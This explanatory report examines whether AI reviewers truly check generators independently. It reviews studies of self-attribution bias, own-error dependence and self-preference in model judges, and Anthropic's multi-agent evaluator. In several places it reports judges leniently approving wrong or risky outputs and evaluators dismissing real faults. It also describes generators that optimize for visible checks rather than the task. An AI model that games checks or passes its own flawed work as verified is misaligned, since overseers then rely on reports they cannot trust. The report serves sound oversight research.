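# Does any part of an AI system check its own output? How to audit the independence of generation and judgment

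## What it means for a system to check its own output

Many AI systems contain a generator, which produces an output such as text, code or a decision, and a judge, which accepts, rejects or scores it. The judge may be an AI model, an ordinary program or a person. For example, a company might receive several hundred supplier contracts a month. One AI agent extracts the payment terms from each contract (the payment deadline, any discount for paying early and any charge for paying late) and writes a short summary. A second agent, labeled "independent reviewer" in the system's diagram, approves the summary or sends it back, and the accounts department pays according to the approved version. If the contract allows 30 days and the summary gives 60, the reviewer is the last chance to catch the mistake before the company pays late.

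The diagram's two boxes and arrow can represent very different systems. A single model may write the summary and then be told to review it in the same conversation. The same model may instead review it in a second session, where it sees the summary but not the conversation that produced it. The developer may buy the writing model and the reviewing model from different vendors. The reviewer may also be a program with no AI that compares the figures in the summary with those in the contract.

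Published systems check their work in equally varied ways. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) compares several. In CAMEL, two agents talk until one agrees with the other. ChatDev, which writes software, uses both a reviewer agent and a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Cursor's coding agent takes and inspects a screenshot of the page it has built. Meiklejohn sorts such designs into self-checks, separate verifiers, and gates that block the work until it passes.

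### Models, agents and traces

A model here means a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that receives text and continues it. The model itself keeps no memory between calls. It relies on its training and its context, which is everything it is given to read before it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation, notes and tool results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search or a calculator. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

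An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the surrounding software the "agent harness" and notes that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Two agents in a diagram are not necessarily two models. In the contract system, the extractor and the reviewer may be one model given two different sets of instructions.

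A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs in one run. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* recommends grading traces because they give more data on why an agent succeeded or failed than black-box tests, which cover only inputs and outputs. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, when a reviewer writes "checked against the contract", that sentence is only model output, and the trace shows whether a tool call opened the contract.

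### What a judge does, and how many organisations use an AI one

At run time, a judge checks an output before it is used, as in the contract system. In testing, developers run the system on prepared tasks and the judge scores the results. In training, the judge's scores serve as rewards that adjust the generator towards outputs that score well. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists comparing models, supplying rewards and selecting synthetic training data among the uses of model judges. The consequences of an error depend on where the judge is used. A judge that overlooks missing late fees lets through one bad summary at run time, but in training it can teach the generator to leave late fees out.

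Anthropic divides judges, which it calls graders, into code, models and people. Code is cheap and reproducible but brittle. For example, a check that searches for "30 days" will reject a correct summary that uses "thirty days". Models can handle variation in wording, but their verdicts can change between runs, and developers need to calibrate them against people. Expert human judgment is the standard for the other two, but it is slow and expensive.

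Surveys have counted how often organisations use one AI to check another, but they don't measure quite the same thing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agent developers between July and October 2025. Among systems in production or pilot use, 52% used a model as judge, 74% used human checks and 42% used rule-based checks; respondents could choose more than one. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the 52% amounts to about 16 systems. In separate interviews, every developer who used a model judge also used human checks. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence cases to experts, and sampled the rest at random. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports 53.3% for model judges and 59.8% for human review. LangChain sells tools for building and evaluating agents, so its survey may over-represent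 people who already use such tools.

Much larger counts are available for public code. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software projects, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which others can review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 cases and a different product in 45,269 (some pull requests had both). Nearly all of these AI-reviewed pull requests are recent, with fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third. The data cannot show whether a person also reviewed the change.

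Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) did look for human reviewers in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, which covers a smaller set of better-known projects. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, 61% had no review at all. Of the 12,975 that had one, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, both AI agents and people reviewed 31%, and people alone reviewed 10%. The human share somewhat overstates human judgment, because 28% of the comments people left were commands to an AI agent.

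Some office workers also check AI answers by asking an AI again. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of just over 100 business users. In the previous 30 days, 37% had "verified" an AI answer by putting the question to a different AI, 15% had re-run it in the same one, and 23% had reworked the numbers from the source data. The sample is small, and Databox sells a data product that it presents as the remedy. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the same habit among UK business leaders, citing research by the firm GWI in which 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

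### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Suppose the contract system produces 1,000 summaries, of which 900 are correct, and the reviewer's verdicts fall out like this:

| | Correct summaries | Wrong summaries | Total |
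|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 864 | 75 | 939 |
| Reviewer rejects | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reviewer gave the right verdict on 864 + 25 = 889 summaries, an accuracy of 88.9%. Its false rejection rate is 4% and its false acceptance rate is 75%. Before review, 10% of the summaries were wrong, and 8% of the approved ones still are. A reviewer that approved every summary unread would have been 90% accurate, because 90% of them were correct to begin with.

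The counts are invented but the rates are realistic. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The model judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, was stricter. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, almost the same rate as the contract reviewer, but it accepted only about 3% of the answers that people had marked incorrect and rejected 15% of those they had marked correct. Two judges with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of more than twenty in how many wrong outputs they accept.

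The two error rates also distort any quality figure that a developer takes from the judge. Write $\theta$ for the true share of correct outputs, $a$ for the false acceptance rate and $r$ for the false rejection rate. The share of outputs that the judge accepts is then, on average,

$$p = \theta(1 - r) + (1 - \theta)a.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a case with $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$. Such a judge makes a system look better than it is when fewer than 75% of its outputs are correct, and worse than it is above that point. A developer who knows both error rates, from a sample that people have labelled, can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

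$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - r - a}.$$

For the contract reviewer, this gives (0.939 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.04 − 0.75) = 0.9, the true figure. For a judge that accepts everything, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the system's quality cannot be calculated from the judge's verdicts.

"False negative" can mean opposite errors in different studies, so readers should check how each study defines it. In *Beyond Case Law*, it is a correct answer that the judge rejected. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which used four models to judge answers for human-rights violations, it is a violation that the judge missed, or a false acceptance in this report's terms. Three of those four judges made more false acceptances than false rejections, in one case by about twenty to one.

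People also miss real errors and flag false ones. Databox showed its respondents an AI-written business summary containing three errors, along with the underlying data. Only 5% found all three, 25% found none, and 28% flagged at least one problem that wasn't there.

### Five things a generator and a judge may share

Error rates describe how often a judge fails but don't explain why it fails on a particular output. A common reason is that the judge relied on the same thing that misled the generator. There are five candidates for this shared source of error.

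Shared context is the easiest link between generator and reviewer to see. If the extractor noted early in the conversation that "the usual 60-day terms apply", a reviewer that reads the conversation starts from that note. The reviewer may also show self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate an output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A fresh context, a new session that contains the output but not the conversation that produced it, removes both influences.

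Starting a fresh context doesn't change the model. Some contracts ask for payment "30 days end of month", which usually means 30 days from the end of the month of the invoice. A model that tends to read this as 30 days from the invoice date will probably read it the same way in a new session. Brand names don't reliably show whether two models are different either, because, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out, two products may run on the same underlying model, and one product may run several.

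A judge's evidence is the material it can examine. Suppose a contract arrives as a scan and the conversion software turns "30 days" into "80 days". Two models from different vendors that both read the converted text will agree on the wrong number. *Agent-as-a-Judge* makes a related point about what it calls passive judges, which score a fixed set of material and cannot retrieve anything missing from it.

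Criteria are the rules for what counts as correct. If the developer told both agents that the payment term is the number in the payment clause, both will ignore an amendment on the last page that changes the term. An ordinary program can have this fault as easily as a model can, since the same developer probably wrote its rules.

Control covers who chooses the judge, who writes its instructions, who sees its rejections and who can overrule them. A vendor that earns a fee for each approved summary has a reason to choose a lenient reviewer, whatever model that reviewer runs on.

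The four versions of the contract system differ on the first four of these as follows.

| Reviewer | Context | Model | Evidence | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Shared | Shared | Shared, unless the review calls a new tool | Usually shared |
| Same model, new session | Separate, if no notes carry over | Shared | Depends on what the session receives | Depends on its instructions |
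| Another vendor's model | Separate, if it does not receive the conversation | Separate, if the products really run different models | Depends on what it receives | Depends on its instructions |
| Program that compares figures | Separate | No model in the judge | The contract, though perhaps the same faulty scan | The developer's rules |

Control has no column because none of the four designs settles it. One team could own both components in every row.

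### Why the question goes to each verdict

So many cells are marked "depends" that a single answer for a whole system rarely means much. In ChatDev, the compiler determines whether the code compiles and no model's opinion affects the result, but the reviewer agent's approval is itself a model's opinion. Calling the whole system "independently checked" would wrongly suggest that the reviewer is as independent as the compiler. Anthropic's guide shows the same mixture in a hypothetical task, fixing a login flaw, where the graders include tests that run the code, a model with a written scoring guide, programs that scan the code for faults, and a check of the security log.

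A single judge's verdicts can also differ in what they are based on. In the contract system, a program might compare the number of days in the summary with the contract, while a model alone decides whether the summary describes the dispute clause fairly. A model reviewer with permission to open the contract may open it for one summary and approve the next without looking, and only the traces will show when the reviewer opened it. An auditor therefore has to check, for each component and each kind of verdict it gives, what the judge relied on that the generator did not.

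People who build and study these systems disagree about which kind of separation makes a check independent. Some think a separate judge with a fresh context is enough, even if it runs on the same model as the generator. Others think the judge must be a different model, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Others think the verdict must rest on evidence from outside the model, such as a test result, a database record or the contract itself. Still others think independence depends on who controls the check, so whoever is responsible for the generator must not be able to choose the judge or overrule it.

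## The view that a separate judge with a fresh context is enough

People who hold this view think most of a model's leniency towards its own work comes from the conversation in which it did that work. A judge in a new session doesn't see that conversation, even if it is the same model. This is also easy to set up, because the developer can make a second call to the model it already uses instead of adding a second vendor.

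Anthropic recommends this arrangement in its guide to Claude Code, its coding agent. The reviewer sees the code changes and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning that led to the changes. Course slides from UT Austin give similar advice. They say the new session has the advantage of having no sunk cost, no earlier approvals and no story to keep up, though it isn't automatically smarter than the old one. Those terms come from human psychology and may not apply to a model.

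### The self-attribution experiment

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this by having models rate the same output in different parts of a conversation. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote an output and rated it within one response. In the previous-turn condition, the output appeared in an earlier response by the model, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context condition, the output appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, and nothing about its position suggested that the model had written it.

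The researchers also varied who had actually written the output. Sometimes the model rated its own work, and sometimes it rated fixed examples by another model or a person, which the researchers had placed in the conversation as if the model had written them. If the rating depended only on the format of the conversation, the bias would be the same in both cases.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper says ten but names eleven), all released in 2024 or 2025. In one coding task, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) to fix a real software problem, then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed whether the patch worked. In another task, the researchers planted comments in the code that steered the model towards insecure solutions. They kept only the patches that followed those comments and asked the model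 how risky each patch was, or whether to approve it. Other tasks involved using a computer, such as handling phishing emails or confidential documents.

For correctness, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. It fell mostly because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

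Those figures are for GPT-5 rating its own patches, and other models may lose more or less. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. In the other model pairs too, the bias was strongest when the judge had actually written the output.

In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted comments when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own work. Without the underlying approval rates, a developer can't tell how many bad patches would get through. Some individual ratings changed much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, and at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals towards more caution were five to ten times rarer.

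Telling the model who had written the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues compared instructions that named the model itself as the author, named another model, or named nobody. For any given judge, the average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Removing the author's name from a summary but leaving the review in the same conversation therefore probably does little to reduce the bias. The researchers also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated risky code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

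### How a biased judge can pass its test

A company might test its contract reviewer on 200 old summaries that contain known errors. It pastes each one into the conversation as the model's earlier answer, asks for a rating, and finds that nearly all of them get a low score. It then decides to approve any summary that scores 8 or more. In daily use, the reviewer rates summaries it has just written. Wrong summaries score higher than in the test, so more of them are approved.

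The test used the right format, but the system hadn't written the examples it rated, so the test missed the condition in which the bias is strongest. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who rely on such tests will overestimate their judges and choose thresholds that don't deliver the accuracy they wanted. Fixed examples are tempting because they are easy to reuse and come with known answers, but a better test would have the system write its own outputs and rate them exactly as it does in use. Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, though. The researchers still found substantial shifts in the phishing scenarios, which were all fixed.

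The experiment is good evidence that a model judges more leniently inside the original conversation, and the researchers say that a new context avoids the problem fairly easily. They used simple prompts and did not test long agent runs with many turns. The experiment also measures only how a rating changes when the same output moves from one place to another, so an error that the model misses in both places produces no change. The size of the gain may also depend on the task. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between same-session and fresh-session review of documents and code with planted errors.

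### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's work

An earlier line of research looked at correction instead of rating. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took questions with a wrong answer or a wrong step and placed the identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. If $c_{\text{ext}}$ is the share of errors the model corrects when they come from the user and $c_{\text{own}}$ is the share it corrects when they appear as its own, the blind spot is

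$$B = 1 - \frac{c_{\text{own}}}{c_{\text{ext}}}.$$

A model has a blind spot of zero if it corrects errors in its own turn as well as it corrects the same errors in a user's message. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%. On one set of school-level maths problems, the models corrected 88% of the errors in the user's message but only 18% of the same errors in their own turn, although they plainly had the knowledge to correct most of them.

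Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, in which the example answers are mostly polished and seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction. Training a small model further on 5,306 reasoning samples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the 14 models' average blind spot by 89%.

None of those 14 models was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, so the 64.5% figure does not describe them. This seems to conflict with the finding that extra reasoning didn't reduce self-attribution bias, but a difference in tasks may explain it. Tsui's models had to continue a solution that contained a planted error, while the models in the other study rated finished work. A model may have learned to backtrack while solving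 a problem and still rate the result leniently.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on a claim was enough to produce the difference. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In some versions they also repeated the step, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in a block labelled as memory. With the best label for each model and type of problem, the share of errors that the model openly named and rejected rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 settings. The changes in the other two were not statistically significant. On maths problems, the share for Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, rose from 17% to 70%. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

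Each setting had only 30 tasks, and the models' final answers barely changed. The models often reached the correct result without mentioning the wrong step, so the gain is fairly unimportant for an agent that only has to produce an answer. It would matter for a judge, whose whole job is to report the error.

These models flagged more errors even though the original conversation was still in their context, but relabelling the work may not be a safe substitute for a new session. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined models after a conversation had pressed them towards a wrong answer, and found that some bias could survive a reset when the old messages stayed in the context. Its tests included a close look at one very small model, so the size of the effect in large ones is uncertain. Still, an instruction to "ignore the above and review this afresh" leaves the old messages in the context,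 so an auditor shouldn't count it as a fresh context.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system that builds whole applications with three agents, one of which only judges. The engineer had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

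1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids technical detail, because a wrong detail at this stage would spread into everything the generator builds later.
2. The generator chooses one feature and proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator criticises the proposal. The two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract", which defines what "done" means for that feature.
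3. The generator writes the code, assesses its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the connections between programs and the state of the database.
5. The evaluator scores the work on several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score falls short, the feature fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults.

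The engineer asked both this system and a single agent with the same model for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The three-agent system planned 16 features over ten rounds of work and produced a game that the engineer could play. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, said in a talk on the same work, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, that it took about six hours and cost about $200.

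This comparison covers one run of each system, and the larger one also had a planner and many more rounds of work. It can't show how much of the improvement came from a separate judge, let alone from that judge's fresh context.

The early evaluators were poor judges even though they worked separately from the generator. Anthropic's engineer saw them identify real faults, then conclude that the faults didn't matter and approve the work. They also tested superficially and missed problems in less obvious parts of the application. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts a person would have disputed, changed the instructions, and repeated this several times. The tuned evaluator still missed some bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

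The engineer makes a weaker claim than the strongest form of this view. Separation does not remove leniency by itself, because the evaluator is still a language model and tends to rate language models' text and designs generously. But separation makes leniency easier to fix, since instructing a separate judge to be sceptical worked far better than trying to make a generator critical of its own work. Prabaker and Wilson compare this to how a person can recognise a bad meal without being able to cook a better one.

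A judge can also be too sceptical. Anthropic warns in the Claude Code guide that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually find some even in sound work, and an agent that tries to fix all of them will add needless code. Stricter instructions may lower the rate of false acceptances but raise the rate of false rejections, so a developer has to measure both before calling the judge better.

### What the generator and evaluator still share

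The two agents in Anthropic's design are separate in some of the five respects and not in others.

| | Generator and evaluator in Anthropic's design |
|---|---|
| Context | Separate sessions and instructions, but both read the specification and the files they exchange |
| Model | Shared: Claude Opus 4.5 in the first version, Opus 4.6 later |
| Evidence | Partly separate: the evaluator operates the running application itself |
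| Criteria | Largely shared, through common written criteria or a negotiated contract |
| Control | Shared: one developer built both agents and tuned the evaluator |

In earlier experiments on web design, the Anthropic engineer gave the generator and the evaluator the same four written criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. A phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the generator's designs towards a particular look. Even its first drafts, which the evaluator hadn't yet seen, were better than those from a model without the criteria. So some of the system's success in design came from giving the generator the criteria, which doesn't require a separate judge.

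For applications, the generator and evaluator are also linked because they negotiate the definition of "done". Negotiation helps because the generator can't set the definition alone and the evaluator can reject weak tests before any code exists. But the generator writes the first proposal, and both agents run on the same model. If neither agent in the contract system thinks to check for an amendment on the last page, the agreed definition will omit that check, and a reviewer following it will approve a summary with the wrong term.

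One remedy is to have someone else write the criteria and to hide some of them from the generator. The company Quilt recommends both on its blog. It argues that criteria written after the work are in effect the producer's own, and that a generator with access to every check can optimize for the checks instead of the task. This is practitioner's advice, not an experimental result.

Anthropic now sells a version of the fresh-context judge. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) explains that the customer writes a task description for the writing agent and a more specific list of criteria for a grader. After each draft, the platform starts a new grader with the same model and tools as the writer but without access to its reasoning. The platform's feedback to the writer begins with "An independent grader found", where "independent" refers only to the grader's separate context.

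In Nowicki and Bhat's example, an agent wrote a short report on the economics of electric car charging stations. The criteria required the figure for a company's net loss to come from its annual or quarterly filing with the US financial regulator. The grader rejected the first draft for citing a news article and the second for citing a press release that the company had filed with the regulator, then accepted the third. The writer's task description would have allowed either rejected source. They warn that without such precise criteria a grader tends to approve everything. If the criteria only require the report to cover a subject, the grader can find a paragraph on it and pass the report without opening any sources.

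Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh context, because the feature also includes written criteria and repeated revision. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which sells the feature. An outside auditor would have trouble examining an individual verdict because, according to the feature's documentation, *Define outcomes*, customers receive the grader's verdict and explanation but not its internal reasoning.

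### Why the evaluator became less valuable

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the Anthropic engineer simplified the system. The new model could build for more than two hours without dividing the work into features, and the evaluator now checked the application after a complete build instead of checking every feature. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the generator now handled well alone.

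The evaluator still helped on harder tasks. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, after a revision, that the record button captured no sound. The engineer concluded that a separate evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do a task reliably by itself. Newer models have presumably moved that boundary again, so developers who added a reviewer for an older model may want to test whether it still catches anything.

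However, the number of detected faults can fall either because the generator is making fewer mistakes or because it is making mistakes that a judge with the same model doesn't notice. Only a check that doesn't depend on the judge can show which is happening. In the game maker, for example, the engineer played the finished game and found a wall too high for the character to jump over.

### What a new session leaves in place

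How fresh a new session is depends on what the developer puts into it. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project notes, at the start of every conversation. If the contract team's notes include "the usual 60-day terms apply", a reviewer that starts in the same project will read that too. Context can also carry over more directly. Prabaker and Wilson's team tried giving the evaluator the generator's traces, but then preferred a structured handoff because the generator's mistaken confidence could pass to the evaluator along with its reasoning.

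How a note is framed also matters. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from a block labelled as memory only 3.3% of the time. When they added one sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. A handoff file headed "verified facts, do not re-check" could plausibly undo much of the benefit of a fresh context.

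A new session also can't give the judge evidence that neither agent can obtain. The evaluator of the music program could set the tempo, add a melody and adjust the volume, but Claude couldn't hear the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

The main thing a judge in a fresh context still shares with the generator is the model's own knowledge. Course slides from UT Austin separate two weaknesses of self-review. An agent's first diagnosis anchors its second look, which a fresh start addresses, but a blind spot of the model family remains and calls for a different model. *Self-Correction Bench* gives some idea of how large the second weakness can be. Its 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of them easy to correct. Tsui also tested three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on errors they had made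 themselves. Even when these errors were presented as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Larger models would presumably correct more, and Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on what the models knew. A judge in a fresh context may also show own-error dependence, a higher chance of accepting a wrong answer when the same model produced it. People who favor using a different model as the judge think that only a change of model can remove this.

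## The view that the judge must be a different model

A fresh context removes the conversation, but the judge still runs on the generator's weights, the numbers set in training that encode what the model learned, including its mistakes. Hiding the author's name doesn't change this, since the mistake that produced a wrong answer can also lead the judge to accept it. People who want a different model as judge think this is the main weakness of a fresh-context review, because the errors that most need catching are the ones the generator treated as correct, and the same model will tend to do so again.

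### The VeriMap audit

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with an audit they call VeriMap. Six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered five public sets of questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows, which organ is affected or how many lesions there are. In a fresh context, the researchers then gave each model the image, the question and its own answer, without saying which model had written it, and asked whether the answer was correct.

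On average, the judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They gave the wrong verdict on 48.5% of all answers, about the same as tossing a coin. The problem was mainly leniency, as the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

The 71.0% figure probably doesn't carry over to other work. The models were small (up to about 8 billion parameters), and medical images seem to be unusually hard to judge. In a side comparison, five models' false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

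A high false acceptance rate also doesn't show that sharing a model is the problem, because a lenient judge would accept wrong answers from any model. Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer, again in fresh contexts and with the author hidden, which produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

### How the analysis separates own errors from leniency

An auditor can arrange the verdicts in a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each generator. Each cell holds the share of that generator's wrong answers that the judge accepted. A lenient judge has high numbers across its whole row, and a generator whose mistakes sound plausible has high numbers down its whole column. Neither leniency nor plausibility can raise only the cell where the judge and the generator are the same model.

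The statistical model estimates how lenient each judge is and how plausible each generator's errors are, then uses both to predict an acceptance rate for each pairing of judge and generator. Own-error dependence is the amount by which acceptance exceeds this prediction when a model judges itself. The analysis also accounts for differences between datasets, for some questions and answers being harder to judge than others, and for some questions being unusually hard for a particular judge.

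All six models showed own-error dependence. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were between 2.32 times (Lingshu-7B) and 8.53 times (MedGemma-1.5-4B) as high when it had produced the answer itself. A judge that accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of this range and about 90% at the high end.

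The extra acceptance might still come from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over others of equal quality, whether they are right or wrong. To check, Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The judges favoured their own correct answers, but they favoured their own wrong answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points more. This difference ranged from −7 to +26 points across models, so ordinary self-preference may explain most of the extra acceptance for some of them.

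A different model may still be a worse judge. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B accepted 92% of its own wrong answers, and its odds ratio of 4.36 suggests that it would accept roughly 72% of similar wrong answers from another model. Phi-4-Multimodal accepted only 46% of its own. Using HuatuoGPT instead of Phi-4 to judge Phi-4's answers would therefore remove the own-error dependence but probably let more errors through.

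### What happens when the same model tries again

One remedy is to hide the answer from the judge, have it solve the problem from scratch, and compare the two results. Jin and colleagues tried this on wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the model repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. By a stricter count, the second attempt was correct only about 8% of the time. Hiding the answer kept it from influencing the model, but the model mostly went wrong in the same way without seeing it.

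When someone re-runs a question in the same AI, a matching answer may not confirm the first one, though 15% of the business users in Databox's survey had treated it as confirmation. In the contract system, two sessions that both produce "30 days from the invoice date" may be repeating the same misreading.

Reusing the verdicts as feedback can lower accuracy. In another experiment, a model answered a question and a fresh copy of it judged the answer. The generator then received the verdict and explanation and tried again, over five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

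When comparing models, a model's agreement with itself may even be a bad sign. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models from five companies to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a physician-validated set, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam benchmark. This is a correlation across only ten models, and within any one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. Still, it suggests that a model's tendency to agree with its own work isn't a good reason for a developer to choose it as its own reviewer.

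### Self-preference, from recognition to familiarity

Research on self-preference began with tasks that have no single correct answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries. If two models judged the same pairs by the same standard, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries would add up to 100%. The totals were higher, so at least one model in each pairing of models was favouring itself.

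Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. Further training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

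Newer models show the preference too, but recognising a name seems to have little to do with it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authors' names hidden. The researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer:

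$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}.$$

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, $D$ is 2. The average $D$ was 1.22 places. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Removing the written criteria made almost no difference. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions.

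Something in the text itself must be producing most of the effect. One candidate is familiarity, since a judge may prefer text that it would have been likely to write. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A model family is a set of similar models from one developer, usually in several sizes. Judges saw text from their own family but never text they had written themselves. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

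The researchers also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). Judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens from their own family as to tokens from other families. Adding this measure to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because good writing might be both easier to predict and better liked. A better test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

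If familiarity causes the bias, switching to another judge from the same model family is a weak remedy. For example, a larger Qwen model judging a smaller Qwen model's output would still have much of the bias.

### Shared lineage behind different names

Two models from different companies can also share habits if one has learned from the other. Suppose the contract vendor uses a large model to write 30,000 example summaries, trains a small extractor on them, and then uses the large model to review the extractor's output. The extractor and the reviewer have different names and sizes, but the extractor learned from the reviewer what a good summary looks like.

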